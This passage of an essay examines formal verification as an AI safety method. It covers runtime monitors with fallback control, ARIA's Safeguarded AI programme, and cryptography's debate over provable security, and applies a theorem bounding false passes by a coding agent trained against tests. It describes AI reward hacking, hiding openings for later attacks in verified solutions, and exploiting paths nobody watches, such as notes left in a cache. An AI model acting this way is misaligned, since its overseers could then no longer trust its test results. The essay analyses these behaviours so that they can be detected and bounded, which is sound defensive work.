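To handle errors that remain in the model, the reply recommends a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next couple of steps. This suits a power grid with a well-understood safe state. It would help less with a coding agent that publishes a customer's data, since no backup can make the data private again.

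Critics also worry that a clever AI could hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check. For example, a coding agent could always pick the program that leaves an opening for a later attack. The reply is to require proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI can convey at most one bit of information, by giving the answer or declining to give it. But most bugs have many acceptable fixes, so a developer would first need a specification that only one of them meets. The reply also includes a weaker option, which is to limit how much freedom the AI has in choosing a solution. This seems more realistic for software.

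The reply's author intends the approach only for fields that people understand well scientifically, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and calls it unpromising for safe chatbots. For those fields, the author's most persuasive point is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and this one makes people write them down. Hatfield-Dodds's threat list would also rely on a model of the world, though an informal one.

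### What the programmes had changed by 2026

The largest test of these ideas described in this debate is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders, Dalrymple and later Nora Ammann, hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

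In November 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work, because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, £18 million went instead to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and the thesis mostly describes plans. Its main evidence that verified software survives real attacks comes from an earlier US military programme, in which verified components withstood testers' sustained attacks on systems including a crewed helicopter.

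ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) favours software because results come faster and because people need tools for overseeing AI that does long research tasks. The critics' objection is also weakest for software, since much of the environment is code that a verifier can read.

Later developments give both sides some support. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would make proofs easy to produce, and the work on 123 libraries shows that it has done so for software. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought modelling and specification were the greater difficulties. Easier proofs about compiled code don't resolve that objection. Ammann's thesis also treats it as open, and includes funding for research on how people can write and audit specifications.

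ARIA argues that feedback from a proof checker would be much harder for an AI system to hack during training than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right about special-casing, which works only because tests check a few inputs. But the checker's verdict is still a proxy, so training on it shifts the search for flaws from the program's inputs to the specification, the axioms and the checker.

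### The same dispute in cryptography

Cryptographers have argued about the worth of proofs for much longer. Koblitz and Menezes want designers to stop using "proof of security" and "provable security". They prefer "argument", because a non-specialist expects a proof to be certain and too technical to question, but feels entitled to examine an argument. Calling something proved can also discourage further study of it.

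Koblitz and Menezes quote Victor Shoup's claim that a proof rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". They reply that this has repeatedly turned out to be wrong, as when Shoup himself found a gap in the proof for OAEP. They do not reject proofs, however, and agree with Jonathan Katz that doing so on grounds of mathematical purity is "snobbery at its purest".

Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, makes the case for proofs that give an engineer a number. The example is CBC-MAC, a method for making tags that reveal tampering. In the 1990s, Rogaway, Mihir Bellare and Joe Kilian proved that if an attacker sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, the chance of forging a new one exceeds the insecurity of the underlying cipher by at most

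2m²q² / 2ⁿ

where n is the number of bits in a block. The standard cipher AES has 128-bit blocks, so a message of one kilobyte has 64 of them. For a billion messages, or about 2³⁰, the formula gives 2 × 2¹² × 2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵, about one in 36 quadrillion. After 2⁴⁸ messages it gives one in about 500,000. An engineer can use these figures to decide when to change the key. The theorem requires all messages to have the same length, and it says nothing about timing, but within those limits the number is useful.

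Rogaway also argues that trying to state a theorem improves the design. In the early 1990s, Rogaway and Bellare read everything they could find about Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity over a network, and never found a definition of its goal. One explanation of Kerberos was a play in which a designer keeps repairing the protocol until a friendly attacker runs out of complaints. A developer who patches each reward hack as testers report it uses much the same method.

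A definition can also be useful when it turns out to be wrong. In 1997, Rogaway and colleagues defined encryption as protecting only secrecy. They later saw that users also expected it to detect tampering, and that programmers often failed to supply the random numbers it required. A new definition covered both problems and led to the authenticated encryption that TLS 1.3 requires. Rogaway attributes its success partly to speed and partly to being easier to use correctly.

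The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how to present it. Rogaway's bound depends on the strength of AES, as Koblitz and Menezes would insist, but a reader who knows this can still use the bound. Koblitz and Menezes's warning matters most for readers who see the word "proved" but not the condition.

### Which benefits carry over to training

The invented theorem limits false passes much as a security proof rules out attacks. As long as its assumptions hold, no method, including one nobody has thought of, can produce false passes in more than 4% of runs.

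For a single finished model, though, direct review may give a better limit. If engineers reviewed 2,000 of the trained agent's runs and found 40 false passes, they could support a limit of 2.6% without the theorem. The theorem is more useful when the company retrains the agent every week, since it needs only a new estimate of the distance each time. The theorem also relies on reviews of the base policy's patches, which may be easier to judge because the base policy never trained against the tests.

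The remaining paths then become a list of things to test. Testers could look for files that survive in the download cache, try tasks from another department, and check fixed programs for new security holes. They could also sort the agent's runs by how many times likelier each is under the trained policy than under the base policy, and read those with the highest ratios first. The rare trick in the example has a ratio of 1,000, so it would stand out as soon as it appeared in a sample.

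The same theorem also redirects the search for flaws toward what it doesn't cover. Koblitz and Menezes cite Brian Snow's observation that security proofs help adversaries by showing them which attacks not to waste effort on. Training has a similar effect even if the AI never sees the theorem. If a penalty removes the gain from common hacks, the remaining ways to raise the score are rare hacks and routes outside the theorem's model, such as notes in the cache. A capable AI that had read the company's statement would also know which paths nobody was watching. The developers should therefore test those paths again after they add the penalty, even if earlier tests found nothing.

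Publishing the assumptions is still worth this risk in most cases, because outsiders can then challenge them. Another company might report that its reviewers missed half the false passes, which would raise the 1.5% to 3% and the limit on the trained agent from 4% to 6.4%. Writing the assumptions down can also improve the design. The proof requires every run to start afresh, so the company has a reason to wipe the cache. Koblitz and Menezes caution that changes made to suit a proof sometimes add complexity and open new weaknesses, so this change needs testing.

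Concrete numbers carry over less well from cryptography. The figure of 2⁻⁵⁵ depends on AES, which cryptographers worldwide have spent decades trying to break, while the coding agent's 4% depends on two engineers' opinions of 2,000 patches.
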